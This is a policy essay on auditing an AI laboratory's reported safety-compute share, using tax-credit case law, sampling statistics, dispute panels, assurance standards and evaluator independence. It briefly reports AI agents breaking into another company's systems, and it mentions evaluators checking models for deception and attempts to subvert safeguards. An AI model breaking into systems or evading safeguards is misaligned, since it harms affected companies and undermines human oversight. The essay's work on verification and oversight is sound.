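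Results from the largest projects do not necessarily apply to smaller ones. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax Court declines to limit discovery for sampled research credit claims*, the qualifying rates of a company's largest and smaller projects often differ considerably. Suppose the lab's largest jobs account for 180,000 of its 300,000 hours. The records support 95% of those hours, because each job had a written plan, but only 62.5% of the other 120,000. The true figure for all 300,000 hours is then 82%, and projecting from the largest jobs would overstate the safety work by 39,000 hours.

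In the U.S. Tax Court case *Kapur v. Commissioner* (2024), the owners of an engineering firm tried to limit their dispute with the IRS by offering two projects that they said made up over 72% of the claimed expenses. The IRS wanted information about all of the firm's 2,000 to 3,000 projects and interviews with 16 employees. The court refused to narrow the inquiry at that stage, partly because the IRS could not choose a representative sample without knowing something about the other projects. It added that the owners could reduce their claim to the projects they were willing to prove.

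Consultants for Phoenix Design Group, another engineering firm, first drew a random sample of 24 of its 238 projects, decided that 20 qualified, and projected the result. When the dispute reached court, the firm asked to limit the case to between three and six of those 20, and the court refused. The two sides later agreed on three trial projects. Grant Thornton's *Tax Court determines no qualified research in judgment sample* reports that none of the three qualified. The ruling did not bind the parties on the other 235 projects, but the court expected it to help them settle.

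Examining a few projects can settle what a definition means, but it cannot establish an error rate. An evaluator could use three hard cases to agree with the laboratory on how to treat interpretability or preference training, then apply the answers to a random sample. The laboratory's agreement matters when the cases are hand-picked. An older IRS directive on research-credit cases lets examiners use a valid statistical sample without the company's consent, but requires written consent for a judgement sample, in which the examiner chooses the items.

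### Whether a sample can replace a full list

Bayer, a drug and chemicals company, asked a court to let it prove its research credits by sampling before it had identified the products and processes behind them. It had spent more than $6 billion on research at 49 US sites and estimated that $175 million was at stake. Its books recorded costs by type of activity, in more than 1,300 cost centres. When the government asked it to list these business components, Bayer said there were more than 100,000 and that its records did not track them individually.

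Bayer's statistician proposed choosing eight sites, then two years for each site, and then 50 cost centres. At each stage, larger claims would be more likely to be chosen. Two years for each of the 50 centres would give 100 units. If Bayer proved 70% of the expenses in those units, it would receive credit for 70% of the expenses everywhere else, and neither side could introduce evidence from outside the sample.

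In *Bayer Corp. & Subsidiaries v. United States*, federal judge Standish (2012) refused to let Bayer use a sample to prove its claim. The law applies its tests to each business component, so Bayer had to identify the components as part of its proof, and he found no authority for forcing the government to accept less. Bayer had said that gathering evidence for the whole claim would take decades. Standish took this as a sign that the company had not kept usable records, and he thought granting the request would reward it for that.

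Bayer had already spent 13,000 hours and $3.6 million collecting documents. The judge was not convinced that this showed an excessive burden, because Bayer had spent 7,000 of those hours preserving data from one old computer, and the five sites searched so far accounted for 49% of the claim.

The refusal had little to do with statistics. Both sides' experts agreed that nothing about research expenses prevented sampling. Bayer's expert wanted to use the sample mean as the estimate, while the government's expert argued for the 95% confidence limit that was less favourable to Bayer, because Bayer had proposed the sampling. The judge did not have to decide which to use.

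Bayer and the government eventually settled, according to a March 2020 entry in Law360's *Bayer Corporation and Subsidiaries v. The United States*. Bayer's lawyers claim in IPB's *Tax Controversies* that they won a motion allowing the company to prove its case by sampling, even without the government's consent. If so, the court must have changed its position after 2012.

Other courts have been more flexible. Tax Notes records that the Tax Court, in *Kapur*, called the Bayer decision instructive but not binding. The blog Federal Tax Procedure (2024) quotes the court as saying that it can order sampling over one side's objection, although it declined to do so in that case. *CRA Holdings US, Inc. and Subsidiaries v. United States Government*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, describes an order to run a pilot by drawing 40 projects at random, to find out whether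 159 project files were suitable for sampling and how large the sample should be. The government had proposed a pilot in Bayer's case too, but Bayer rejected it as a waste of time.

Even with an accepted sample, a company has to know its business components. According to IRS legal advice, the four tests still apply to each component the company relies on. Draft instructions for the research-credit form, described in EY's *Newly released draft instructions reveal how IRS expects taxpayers to complete Form* (2025), would require a company to report its largest components whether or not it had sampled them.

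An AI laboratory could largely avoid Bayer's problem by giving the evaluator its whole compute ledger and asking it to check only 100 hours in detail. But if the ledger recorded only teams and hours, the laboratory would be in much the same position as Bayer with its cost centres.

### Sampling the hours that nobody claimed

Checking claimed hours can only confirm or reduce the safety total. The PCAOB tells auditors who are looking for omissions to sample from a source that includes them. Here, that source is the 9,400,000 research hours that the laboratory did not claim.

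If 1% of those hours are safety work, they add 94,000 hours to the 366,000 already supported, and the share rises from 3.7% to 4.6%. An examiner who tested only the claimed jobs would have reported a figure about a fifth too low. The 94,000 hours missed are also more than the 54,000 hours of error in the sampled claims.

Finding such a small fraction takes a large sample. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 unclaimed hours has a 37% chance of containing no safety work. If it contains one hour of safety work, the one-sided 95% limits on the rate run from almost zero to about 4.7%, which would put the safety share between 3.7% and 8.0%. A sample of 1,000 hours that contains ten hours of safety work narrows that range to between 4.2% and 5.3%. For proportions this low, the IRS requires limits calculated from the binomial or a similar distribution, because the usual formula based on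 the normal curve is unreliable.

The examiner could save work by searching the ledger first. Suppose a search for evaluation programs and known safety datasets finds 200,000 unclaimed hours, and 40 of 100 hours drawn from them are safety work. The estimate is then 80,000 hours, with a lower limit of about 64,000. The lower limit from 1,000 random draws was only about 51,000. The search would miss safety jobs with unusual code, so the examiner should still draw some hours from the rest of the unclaimed hours.

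### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen consider basic logging, classification and disclosure too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. In Supplement B of their proposal, they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% despite those incentives. The figure is a reasoned estimate, not the result of a trial audit.

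Its value for a safety share depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If the error is 6% of the hours claimed as safety, the invented laboratory's claim of 600,000 hours could be off by 36,000, and its true share would be between about 5.6% and 6.4%. If the error is 6% of all research compute, it could be 600,000 hours, as large as the claim itself, and the true share could be anywhere from zero to 12%.

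The larger error would matter much less for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to enforce a limit on capabilities research. In their example disclosures, capabilities research takes about two-thirds of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. An auditor whose estimate could be off by six percentage points could still easily tell those two apart. But the same method may be far too rough to certify a safety share of 6%.

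Any such estimate also assumes that examiners recognise mislabelled work when they see it. If the laboratory had included 15,000 hours of capability work among the 300,000 hours being sampled, a random draw of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those hours. But a researcher could have disguised the work by giving it a plausible purpose and running a few safety tests alongside it.

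Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Suppose examiners accepted one-third of the unsupported work because the laboratory had disguised it. The sample would show 18% unsupported when the true figure was 27%, and the correct safety share would be about 3.4%, below the supposedly cautious limit of 3.5%. To test for this, the evaluator could mix in some jobs whose true purpose is known, including a few that safety researchers have disguised, and count how many the examiners get wrong.

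## Settling disputed classifications

An examiner who has traced a job to its records still has to decide whether it was safety work, and the laboratory may disagree. Under the exclusions suggested earlier, the invented laboratory's safety share ranges from 1.2% to 3.2%, depending on how disputes over its interpretability project and its automated researcher are settled. Tax authorities have a fixed sequence of steps for such disagreements, though completing it can take a very long time.

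### From the first query to the court

When a company amends an old tax return to claim the research credit, the examiner begins with a standard questionnaire about its records and methods. The IRS made this questionnaire mandatory in its 2008 guide and told examiners to review the answers with a specialist adviser on the credit. The company must cite the page in its binders that answers each question. If the claim relies too heavily on interviews and estimates, the examiner can consider rejecting it or sending it back at that point.

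If the claim goes further, an IRS engineer may review the technical side. Richard Bernstein, who did this work for 17 years, describes it in Tax Stringer's *A CPA's Guide to Navigating an IRS R&D Tax Credit Audit*. The engineer decides whether the work passed the four tests and whether each expense belongs to the right business component, then writes the explanation that goes with the notice of proposed adjustment, which states what the IRS wants to change and why. Many engineers demand time records made during the research, but Bernstein says they rarely have time to examine them closely and will probably trace only a few entries.

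Disputes also involve a good deal of bargaining. Bernstein advises companies to identify their weak projects early and be ready to give them up in exchange for acceptance of stronger ones. The engineer has to justify any concession to technical reviewers, but Bernstein still thinks the engineer's personality is often the biggest influence on the result.

Bargaining works well enough for a tax bill, because both sides mainly need to agree on a sum, but it would suit a safety share less well. If the laboratory and its evaluator split the 200,000 disputed hours evenly, the share would be 2.2%, but perhaps neither would believe that figure described the work.

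A company that rejects the proposed adjustment can go to IRS Appeals, where an officer weighs each side's chances in court and can settle for part of the credit. If they don't settle, the IRS sends a notice of deficiency, and the company normally has 90 days to petition the Tax Court without paying first. The company still bears the burden of proof there, so an examiner has little reason to open with a moderate offer. According to The Tax Adviser, agents often disallowed the whole credit as their first negotiating position in the years after the 2008 guide.

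### A loss and a win

In *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024), the U.S. Tax Court ruled against an engineering firm on all three projects at trial. The firm designs heating, electrical, plumbing and fire-protection systems for hospitals and laboratories. It described its design process in six stages and compared it to the scientific method. The judge accepted that the work was highly complex, but he wanted to know what the engineers had not known at the start of each project and what they had done to find out. Mostly he found a problem and a solution, with no evidence of the steps between them.

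Employees' time sheets showed 16,650 hours on one hospital, many under descriptions such as "design" or "mark-ups", and the judge could not match those hours to the problems the engineers had talked about in court.

The firm's work on a steam pipe for a university building looked the most like an experiment. Steam at more than 400 degrees would enter a pipe in much cooler ground, which could make the pipe expand and rupture. The engineers modelled the stress and kept changing the pipe's shape until the modelled pipe no longer ruptured. One of them testified that only he and two colleagues had worked on it, but a fourth employee's time sheet mentioned the steam line. The judge then could not tell who else had worked on the pipe but recorded the time under a vaguer description, and the firm got no credit for the work.

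Estech Systems, a maker of office telephone systems with about 125 employees, also relied on a description of its development process and on estimates of its employees' time. In *Suder v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014), named after the company's founder, the U.S. Tax Court accepted 11 of the 12 projects that both sides had agreed to treat as representative of 76. It rejected the twelfth, which let users change the colours, fonts and buttons on their screens, because the law treats such changes as cosmetic.

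The estimates came from a senior manager, Harvey Wende, who wrote down each year what percentage of each employee's time had gone to research. Other companies have lost their credit over estimates like these. But Wende ran product development, knew most of the staff, and had asked about the people he knew less well. He testified for four days in defense of his figures. The company also had specifications, test data and bug reports for its projects, and eight former employees called by the IRS supported much of what Wende had said.

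The judge gave little weight to the opinion of the IRS's expert, who had a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT and called many of the projects routine. The expert had not compared any circuit boards or code with a competitor's, and he testified that he had relied on his knowledge of English to decide what was routine.

Estech lost far more over the amount of its founder's pay than over the cosmetic project. It had claimed 75% of his pay as research wages, and in 2004 he was paid $8.7 million for working 20 to 30 hours a week. The judge decided that about $2.4 million would have been reasonable. That decision alone removed almost half of the research wages the company had claimed for the year. An evaluator could similarly agree with a laboratory on how to classify a project but find that the laboratory had charged too many hours to it.

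Other companies should be careful about relying on *Suder*. Taft's *R&D Tax Credits* cites *George v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, February 2026), a case about research on broiler chickens, as a reminder that the rule allowing estimates has limits.

### Penalties for careless claims

A company that was negligent, or that understated its tax substantially, can owe a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax. If it wrongly claimed a $100,000 credit, it would repay the $100,000 plus a $20,000 penalty and interest. Phoenix had agreed with the IRS before the ruling that it would owe penalties if all three projects failed, so the judge did not have to assess how careful it had been. Grant Thornton's *IRS wins R&D credit case on insufficient uncertainty test* reports that in a 2023 case about air-pollution equipment, the court upheld penalties for negligence and substantial understatement.

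A company can avoid the penalty by showing that it had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Estech's owners avoided it this way, partly because the judge considered the credit one of the most complicated provisions in the tax code. In *George*, the court accepted that the company had reasonably relied on a credit consultancy, according to Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026). Siemer Milling also avoided a penalty because it had relied on its accountants in good faith, according to EY (2019).

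A penalty for overstating a safety share would have to take another form, because striking out extra hours to punish a careless laboratory would make the published share too low. The evaluator could instead publish a finding of carelessness and draw a larger sample the next quarter at the laboratory's expense. A laboratory that asked for a ruling, described its work accurately and followed the answer should face no penalty, even if the reviewers later change their minds.

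### Separating the technical question from the money

Grant Thornton notes that the Phoenix trial dealt only with whether the work was research and left the related spending aside. Australia and Canada similarly separate the nature of the work from the spending in every case.

In Australia, a company first registers its research activities with a government board, Industry Innovation and Science Australia, and then claims a tax offset for its spending from the Australian Taxation Office. Registration doesn't mean the work qualifies. The board can examine the activities later, and its findings about them bind the tax office, which checks the spending.

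In Canada, both reviewers work for the tax agency. A research and technology advisor judges the work, and a financial reviewer judges the costs. If the company disagrees with the result, it can file an objection and then go to court.

In Australia, the people who collect the tax do not make the technical decision, but a company may have to dispute its activities with the board and its costs with the tax office. Canada's reviewers can deal with both in the same visit, which helps when the two questions overlap.

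Disputes about classification and measurement would overlap less often for compute, because the ledger counts each job's hours automatically. Once somebody has ruled that a job was safety work, there is usually nothing left to dispute. Dual-purpose work is the exception, because somebody who understands training has to say what the safety examples in a post-training run were for, and somebody who understands cost allocation has to check the key used to divide the run's hours. A laboratory's reviewers could therefore work separately on most jobs, as in Australia, and in pairs on the few large shared runs, as in Canada.

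### What a professional's evidence is worth

Get Onbord was a small British software company that tried to build an AI system for checking the identity and risk of a financial firm's new customers. HMRC refused its claim for research relief, and the company appealed. The case depended partly on what a "competent professional" in the field could have worked out, which is the UK test for technological uncertainty.

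The company's main witness was a former director, Mr Cahill. He had no formal qualifications in software development, but he had written code and spent more than 25 years building models for investment banks. He had also led the work he was describing, so he was hardly a neutral witness. The tribunal still accepted him as a competent professional and ruled for the company (ICAEW, *Software company wins R&D tax relief case*, 2024).

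HMRC had objected to the company's use of existing code. According to the tax publisher Ross Martin, the project relied heavily on open-source software. The tribunal decided that a solution can count as research even if parts of it are not new. An AI laboratory would need the same ruling, since nearly every safety experiment runs on code and models built for another purpose.

The HMRC officer in charge of the case had no experience of technology and had never handled a software claim. He had taken advice from HMRC's in-house software developers but did not know their qualifications. The tribunal found him honest but his evidence "of no real help". Matthew Greene, a tax litigator, complains that HMRC too often rejects claims by saying it has consulted "internal specialists".

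Get Onbord's evidence therefore faced very little expert opposition, and a better-prepared opponent might have weakened it more. Haslehurst, in *Get Onbord Ltd*, urges caution about celebrating the win, because the decision does not bind other tribunals. Other claimants have lost under the same guidelines. The publisher Flame Tree lost partly because it could not prove that a competent professional had been involved, and in May 2026 the First-tier Tribunal dismissed another appeal in *Beer Express Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026).

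An evaluator should take a laboratory researcher's explanation of an experiment seriously, as long as someone present knows enough to question it. If the researcher says that a run on chess positions was really a test for deception, a reviewer who has trained models can ask why chess was the right choice and what result would have counted as deception. The HMRC officer would have had to accept or reject the explanation without being able to test it.

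### Rulings given in advance

A company can avoid some of these disputes by asking the tax authority before it claims. The IRS offers pre-filing agreements, which settle an issue before the company files its return. Other countries have similar schemes specifically for research.

| Country | Scheme | What it settles | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Advance finding | Whether the activities described are eligible, for the year of the application and the next two | Established, and binding on the tax office |
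| United Kingdom | Advance assurance | Whether HMRC will accept a small first-time claimant's research, for up to three accounting periods | The government announced a pilot of a more targeted service, to begin in spring 2026 |
| Canada | Pre-claim approval | Whether a project qualifies, before the company claims for it | The government set April 2026 as the starting date |

The Australian board can also rule on a whole class of work. In 2022 it issued a determination covering certain clinical trials, so companies running them no longer have to argue from scratch that each trial qualifies.

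An advance ruling protects a company only if the work goes as described, and research often doesn't. A company might get approval to study a new battery material, find that it doesn't work and spend the rest of the year on a better casing. It would then need a new ruling for the casing or have to claim the work without that protection.

### Why disputes take so long

In June 2026, the U.S. Tax Court issued its opinion in *Smith v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a case about credits that an architecture firm claimed for 2008 and later years.

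| Case | Earliest research year in dispute | Tax Court opinion | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suder* | 2004 | 2014 | 10 |
| *Phoenix Design Group* | 2013 | 2024 | 11 |
| *George* | 2012 | 2026 | 14 |
| *Smith* | 2008 | 2026 | 18 |

The parties could not settle these disputes, so ordinary disputes are probably much shorter. But a laboratory reporting quarterly would have published 72 more safety-share figures in the time it took to resolve *Smith*.

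Much of the delay comes from reconstructing why a company did something. If the company has no record of its reasons, it has to find witnesses who remember them, and the other side has to find witnesses who dispute that account. Even in *Suder*, where the company had kept good records, the trial lasted three weeks and produced more than 3,500 pages of testimony and 170,000 pages of exhibits.

Reviewers who don't know the field ask for more documents than they need because they can't tell which ones matter, or they reject the claim and leave the question to a judge, who usually knows even less about the technology.

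Courts also work out the meaning of the law one case at a time. The decision in *Smith* depended largely on the exclusion for research that somebody else funds. KPMG (2026) describes the decision as part of a recent trend, visible in a 2024 appeals-court decision, away from older readings that favored taxpayers more. The architects could not have known in 2008 how courts would read the exclusion 16 years later.

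British tribunals can be faster. Get Onbord's appeal has a 2022 reference number, and the tribunal ruled in July 2024, according to RandDTax's *GOL’s R&D Tax Credit Claim vs HMRC’s Claim Denial* (2024). But by then the company was in liquidation. The Beer Express hearing took one day, and the decision followed four weeks later.

### A technical panel

A laboratory and its evaluator could agree on a much shorter procedure before the quarter begins. It might run as follows:

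1. The evaluator sends a written query that names the job and the record that raised the doubt.
2. Within two weeks, the laboratory replies with records that it made before the query arrived, and lets the evaluator interview the job's owner.
3. If they still disagree, a panel of three people rules within 30 days on what the work was. The evaluator then takes the hours from the compute ledger.
4. Either side can ask once for a second panel with different members, whose ruling is final.

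The laboratory would carry the burden of proof, as a taxpayer does. The disputed hours would be left out of the safety share and listed beside it until the panel ruled. The invented laboratory would therefore report 1.2%, with another 2% in dispute, and would gain nothing by prolonging the argument. There is a small risk that an overzealous evaluator could hold down a laboratory's share by querying everything, so the panel should publish how many of the evaluator's queries were justified.

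Suppose the panel splits both disputed projects along the lines of the earlier examples. It counts the 70,000 interpretability hours on concealed reasoning but not the 30,000 on arithmetic. It also counts the 70,000 hours the automated researcher spent training its code checker, but not the 30,000 it spent making itself faster. The checker hours count only on the condition that the laboratory does not use the finished checker to train a product. Adding the 120,000 hours of evaluations brings the safety work to 260,000 hours, a share of 2.6%.

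The panel could then turn the second decision into an advance ruling for every job of the same type. The ruling might classify training a model to detect errors as safety work if the job's owner names the danger before launch and the laboratory keeps the detector out of product training. If the laboratory ran 2,000 such jobs the next quarter, the evaluator would only have to check a sample of them against those two conditions. Without the conditions, the ruling would be much easier to abuse.

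Other laboratories could use these decisions if the panel published them. The IRS publishes rulings it gives to individual taxpayers, with identifying details removed, but other taxpayers can't cite them as precedent. The panel should let laboratories cite its decisions, since one purpose of publishing them would be to get similar jobs treated alike.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve than it is in tax, because there are so few developers that an unusual experiment could identify the one that ran it. The panel could wait six months, release decisions in batches and describe the work in general terms. It would still need to include the facts that decided the case, because a notice saying only that "a training experiment" did not qualify would not help anyone classify other work.

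### Correcting past figures

Tax law limits how long and on what grounds an authority can reopen an old claim. In 2023, HMRC tried to withdraw relief from the software company Realbuzz for the year to April 2020, after rejecting its claim for the following year. Some projects had run in both years. Tax Journal reports that a tribunal ruled the attempt invalid because the law restricts reopening a claim when the relevant information was already available to HMRC. Realbuzz had sent a report on its projects with the earlier claim.

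This protects companies from endless uncertainty about their tax bills. A laboratory needs less of that protection for a published safety share, because correcting the figure doesn't require anyone to find money they have already spent. Readers comparing quarters are better off with the correct figure, however late it is. The restriction would make more sense for penalties. If the evaluator had seen all the relevant records and accepted the job's classification, the laboratory should correct the number without being blamed.

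Suppose the invented laboratory reports 2.6%, then uses the code checker to train a product six months later. The condition in the ruling no longer holds, so the laboratory removes the 70,000 hours from its safety total and restates the earlier quarter as 1.9%.

Restating a figure for every small change would confuse readers, so the laboratory could correct large errors immediately and the rest in a yearly revision. With a threshold of 25,000 hours, or a quarter of a percentage point, the code checker would need an immediate correction. The laboratory should publish the old figure, the new one and the reason together. If it kept revising its shares downwards, readers would start to assume the next one was too high.

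### Who could sit on the panel

The companies that do frontier AI research employ most of the people able to judge it. Universities and government institutes employ some, but these researchers may never have seen one of the largest training runs, and former laboratory staff may still own shares in their old employer. The companies could lend researchers to judge one another's classifications, but those researchers would see a competitor's secrets and have a reason to be lenient. If they let another laboratory count its preference training as safety work, they could hope for the same treatment.

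A mixed panel would reduce these problems but not remove them. One member could be a researcher who had left a different laboratory and held no shares in any, another could come from a university or public institute, and the third could be an experienced examiner of records. Publishing the decisions would also help other researchers see whether the panel had started approving classifications with too little scrutiny.

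The panel would also need less frontier expertise than the objection suggests. An ordinary examiner can use records to check whether somebody wrote down a purpose before launch and whether a product team later used the result. The IRS's expert in *Suder* had the right training but failed because he had not looked closely at the products.

Some disputes would still depend on scientific judgement, such as whether an odd experiment on a model's internal activity could ever reveal deception. If the panel can't tell, the hours count as capability work, because the burden of proof is on the laboratory. This rule would most disadvantage highly original safety research, which outsiders are least likely to understand at first. The laboratory could report such hours as unresolved and ask for a new ruling once it had results.

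### Whether precedent can keep up

The courts took until 2026 to rule on buildings that architects worked on in 2008. A ruling about an AI training method could be out of date within a year, and the lab may have abandoned the technique before anyone settles what it was for.

A ruling that depends on why a laboratory ran an experiment and what it did with the result should survive a change of technique, but one that lists approved techniques would not. The UK tribunal that heard Get Onbord's appeal had no special rule for AI, and it found guidelines written for science and technology in general adequate. Australia can rule on clinical trials as a class because they follow recognised phases, but AI research has nothing as stable.

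The panel could also let each ruling expire after four quarters unless renewed. If the panel changed a ruling, the laboratory would restate earlier quarters, as it would after changing its own definition. Laboratories would have less certainty than an Australian company with a three-year finding, but would spend less time defending categories that no longer matched their work.

The first year would be the hardest because the panel would have no earlier decisions to rely on. It would have to argue most of its cases from scratch, and a laboratory's disputed hours could easily outnumber the accepted ones.

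## Who signs the certificate and what it says

Once a panel has ruled on the disputed jobs, an examiner can sign a report of the result. Accountants have international standards for such reports, and the wording these allow depends on how much the accountant checked and how precise the claim was.

### Findings, limited assurance and reasonable assurance

In an agreed-upon procedures report, the accountant carries out checks that the client accepted beforehand and reports what each one found, without giving an opinion. For the invented laboratory, one check might be to draw 100 claimed GPU-hours at random and count how many came from jobs whose owners had recorded a purpose before launch. If 91 did, readers would have to decide for themselves what the other nine meant for the 6%. Each check has to be factual, so the accountant could not be asked to decide whether a job was really safety work.

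An assurance report states a conclusion at one of two levels defined by ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on claims other than past financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, the level used in financial audits, the examiner gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest a material error.

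Suppose a laboratory's safety share rose from 6% to 9% in one quarter. An examiner giving limited assurance might ask managers why and check that their answer matched the list of new projects. An examiner giving reasonable assurance would also trace computing jobs to their code and data, even if the explanation sounded plausible.

Limited and reasonable assurance both require sufficient evidence and suitable criteria, which here means a usable definition of safety work. The criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, and readers must be able to see them. "Reliable" means that competent examiners who applied them to the same jobs would reach much the same answer. Limited assurance requires less evidence but equally good criteria, so an examiner can't make up for a vague definition by offering a weaker certificate.

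### What a safety share could support today

No examiner could properly give either level of assurance on the hypothetical lab's 6% figure as it stands, because its correctly labelled hours came to 6%, 4% or 2% depending on the definition used. For the safety share as a whole, the strongest report available today is an agreed-upon procedures report.

The claim about the safety share can be broken into parts, and an examiner could reach stronger conclusions about some of them by testing each one separately. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, has designed its work at OpenAI this way. A team of six will spend four months inside the company, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will test four claims, such as that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat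 Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will not rule on whether OpenAI's models are safe in general.

| Claim by the invented laboratory | Main evidence | Strongest report today |
|---|---|---|
| All chips together ran for 15,000,000 GPU-hours | Suppliers' confirmations and test jobs | Reasonable assurance, once the laboratory has explained the missing 400,000 hours |
| Research took 10,000,000 of those hours | The compute ledger | Limited assurance, if the laboratory has defined research clearly |
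| Safety examples made up 40% of the tokens in the dual-purpose run | The training data | Reasonable assurance, if the laboratory marked the examples beforehand |
| Another 300,000 hours served only safety | Stated purposes, code and interviews | Agreed-upon procedures |

Assurance on the 40% would cover the count of tokens but not the choice of tokens as the key.

To get limited assurance on the whole share, the lab would have to publish its definition, exclusions and allocation key before the quarter began, and send hard cases to a panel. It would not have to wait for an industry standard, because ISAE 3000 lets a company write its own criteria. But the examiner would have to reject a definition written to make the lab look good, because it would not be neutral.

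Reasonable assurance would also require better evidence. The laboratory would have to record the purpose of each job before launch and keep a full history of edits. The examiner would have to test during the quarter whether staff used the system properly, sample the unclaimed hours, and find out how often disguised capability work gets past the reviewers.

Evaluators have so far had enough time for the lower level at most. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the break-in had six days on site in total. It also reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. At an hour per job, three people could check 100 jobs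 in a little over four working days. Checking 1,000 unclaimed hours, each from a different job, would take them about 42 more days.

### A specimen conclusion

Suppose the invented laboratory has published its definition in advance, accepts the examiner's corrections from the sampling example and restates its share as 3.7%. A conclusion with limited assurance could then read:

> The laboratory states that 3.7% of its research compute, or 366,000 of 10,000,000 GPU-hours, went to safety work from 1 April to 30 June. Safety work means work that studies or prevents a named harm from AI systems, under the definition the laboratory published in March. The total covers all research and development, including failed and unlabelled jobs. One training run of 300,000 GPU-hours served both safety and performance, and the laboratory counts 40% of it as safety work, in proportion to tokens. The examiner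 tested a random sample of the other claimed hours and estimates with 90% confidence that the share is between 3.5% and 3.8%. The share excludes compute for serving customers and any safety work among the 9,400,000 research hours that the laboratory did not claim, which the examiner did not test. On the basis of this limited work, the examiner found no reason to believe that the claimed safety hours are wrong by more than 50,000.

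The range allows only for sampling error. A reader who thought 30% was the right allocation key for the shared run would get a share of 3.4%, which is outside the range. Any safety work among the untested hours could change the share even more. A newspaper that printed only "3.7%, independently checked" would leave out most of what a careful reader needs.

If the laboratory had insisted on 6%, the examiner would have had to give an adverse conclusion, which states that the figure is wrong. A listed company can't easily hide a bad audit opinion, because it has to publish audited accounts, but a laboratory that reports its figure voluntarily could withhold both the figure and the report. The contract should therefore be signed before anyone knows the conclusion, and should require the laboratory to publish it.

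### Paying the examiner

Professional rules forbid financial auditors from taking a fee that depends on the result. If the lab paid $500,000 for a certificate stating a safety share of 6% and nothing for a lower figure, its examiner would have much the same incentive as a tax adviser who takes a share of the relief.

Auditors also may not audit their own work. A firm that designed the compute ledger, or decided which jobs went into the safety column, could hardly be trusted to find fault with either. This rule could disqualify some of the people who know the work best. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI debug its training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Goodfire later had to classify those runs, it would be judging work it had helped with.

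Evaluators' own tests also use compute, which a developer might reasonably count as safety work. That compute should go on a separate line, and someone other than the evaluators should check it.

The company under audit pays the auditor, who would like to keep the client. US law reduces this conflict of interest for listed companies. A committee of outside directors hires the auditor, the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, and a public board inspects the work of the larger audit firms. AI evaluators have no equivalent system.

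Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Even if Accenture's report were honest, it could have trouble convincing readers that this other business had not influenced it.

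Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the developer still controls access to its models. METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, takes no payment from AI companies. But it has disclosed that working with unreleased models, and using the companies' products without paying for all the compute, gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). NPR also reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model after agreeing on five. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

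Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who work inside a company become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would help, but the field is small. The safety consultant Robin Bloomfield told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Apollo Research addresses the clearest conflicts of interest by excluding anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

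### What AI developers have offered

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed the same day. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators under the partnership will have access comparable to an employee's and can check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. The tasks it lists for the partnership itself are testing models and safeguards. Anthropic had said the day before that embedded evaluators would monitor metrics such as its 6%, so its plan covers compute, but Accenture may not be the one to examine it.

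More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. Both conditions are close to the rules for financial auditors. They also want several evaluators at each company, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. They do not mention compute records. An evaluator with that access could probably see the ledger if assigned to check the safety share, but not necessarily if assigned to test a model.

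On 29 September, executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. A developer could meet that commitment without showing anyone its records of compute use.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and will see the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. This material would help an examiner judge what the run was for, but the examiner would still need to know how many GPU-hours it took and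 how many the rest of the company used.

| Arrangement | What evaluators examine | Does it reach compute records? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Models, safeguards and safety commitments | Yes in principle, since Anthropic listed monitoring its metrics among their tasks |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Models, training, tests and monitoring | Not among the resources that OpenAI lists |
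| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Depends on the evaluation | Only if the evaluation concerns compute |
| White House accord | Safety practices | No specific commitment |

OpenAI's list of resources includes source code, training data, technical documentation and talks with researchers. All of these would help to classify a job, so adding the compute ledger would be a fairly small step technically, though it might be a larger one commercially.

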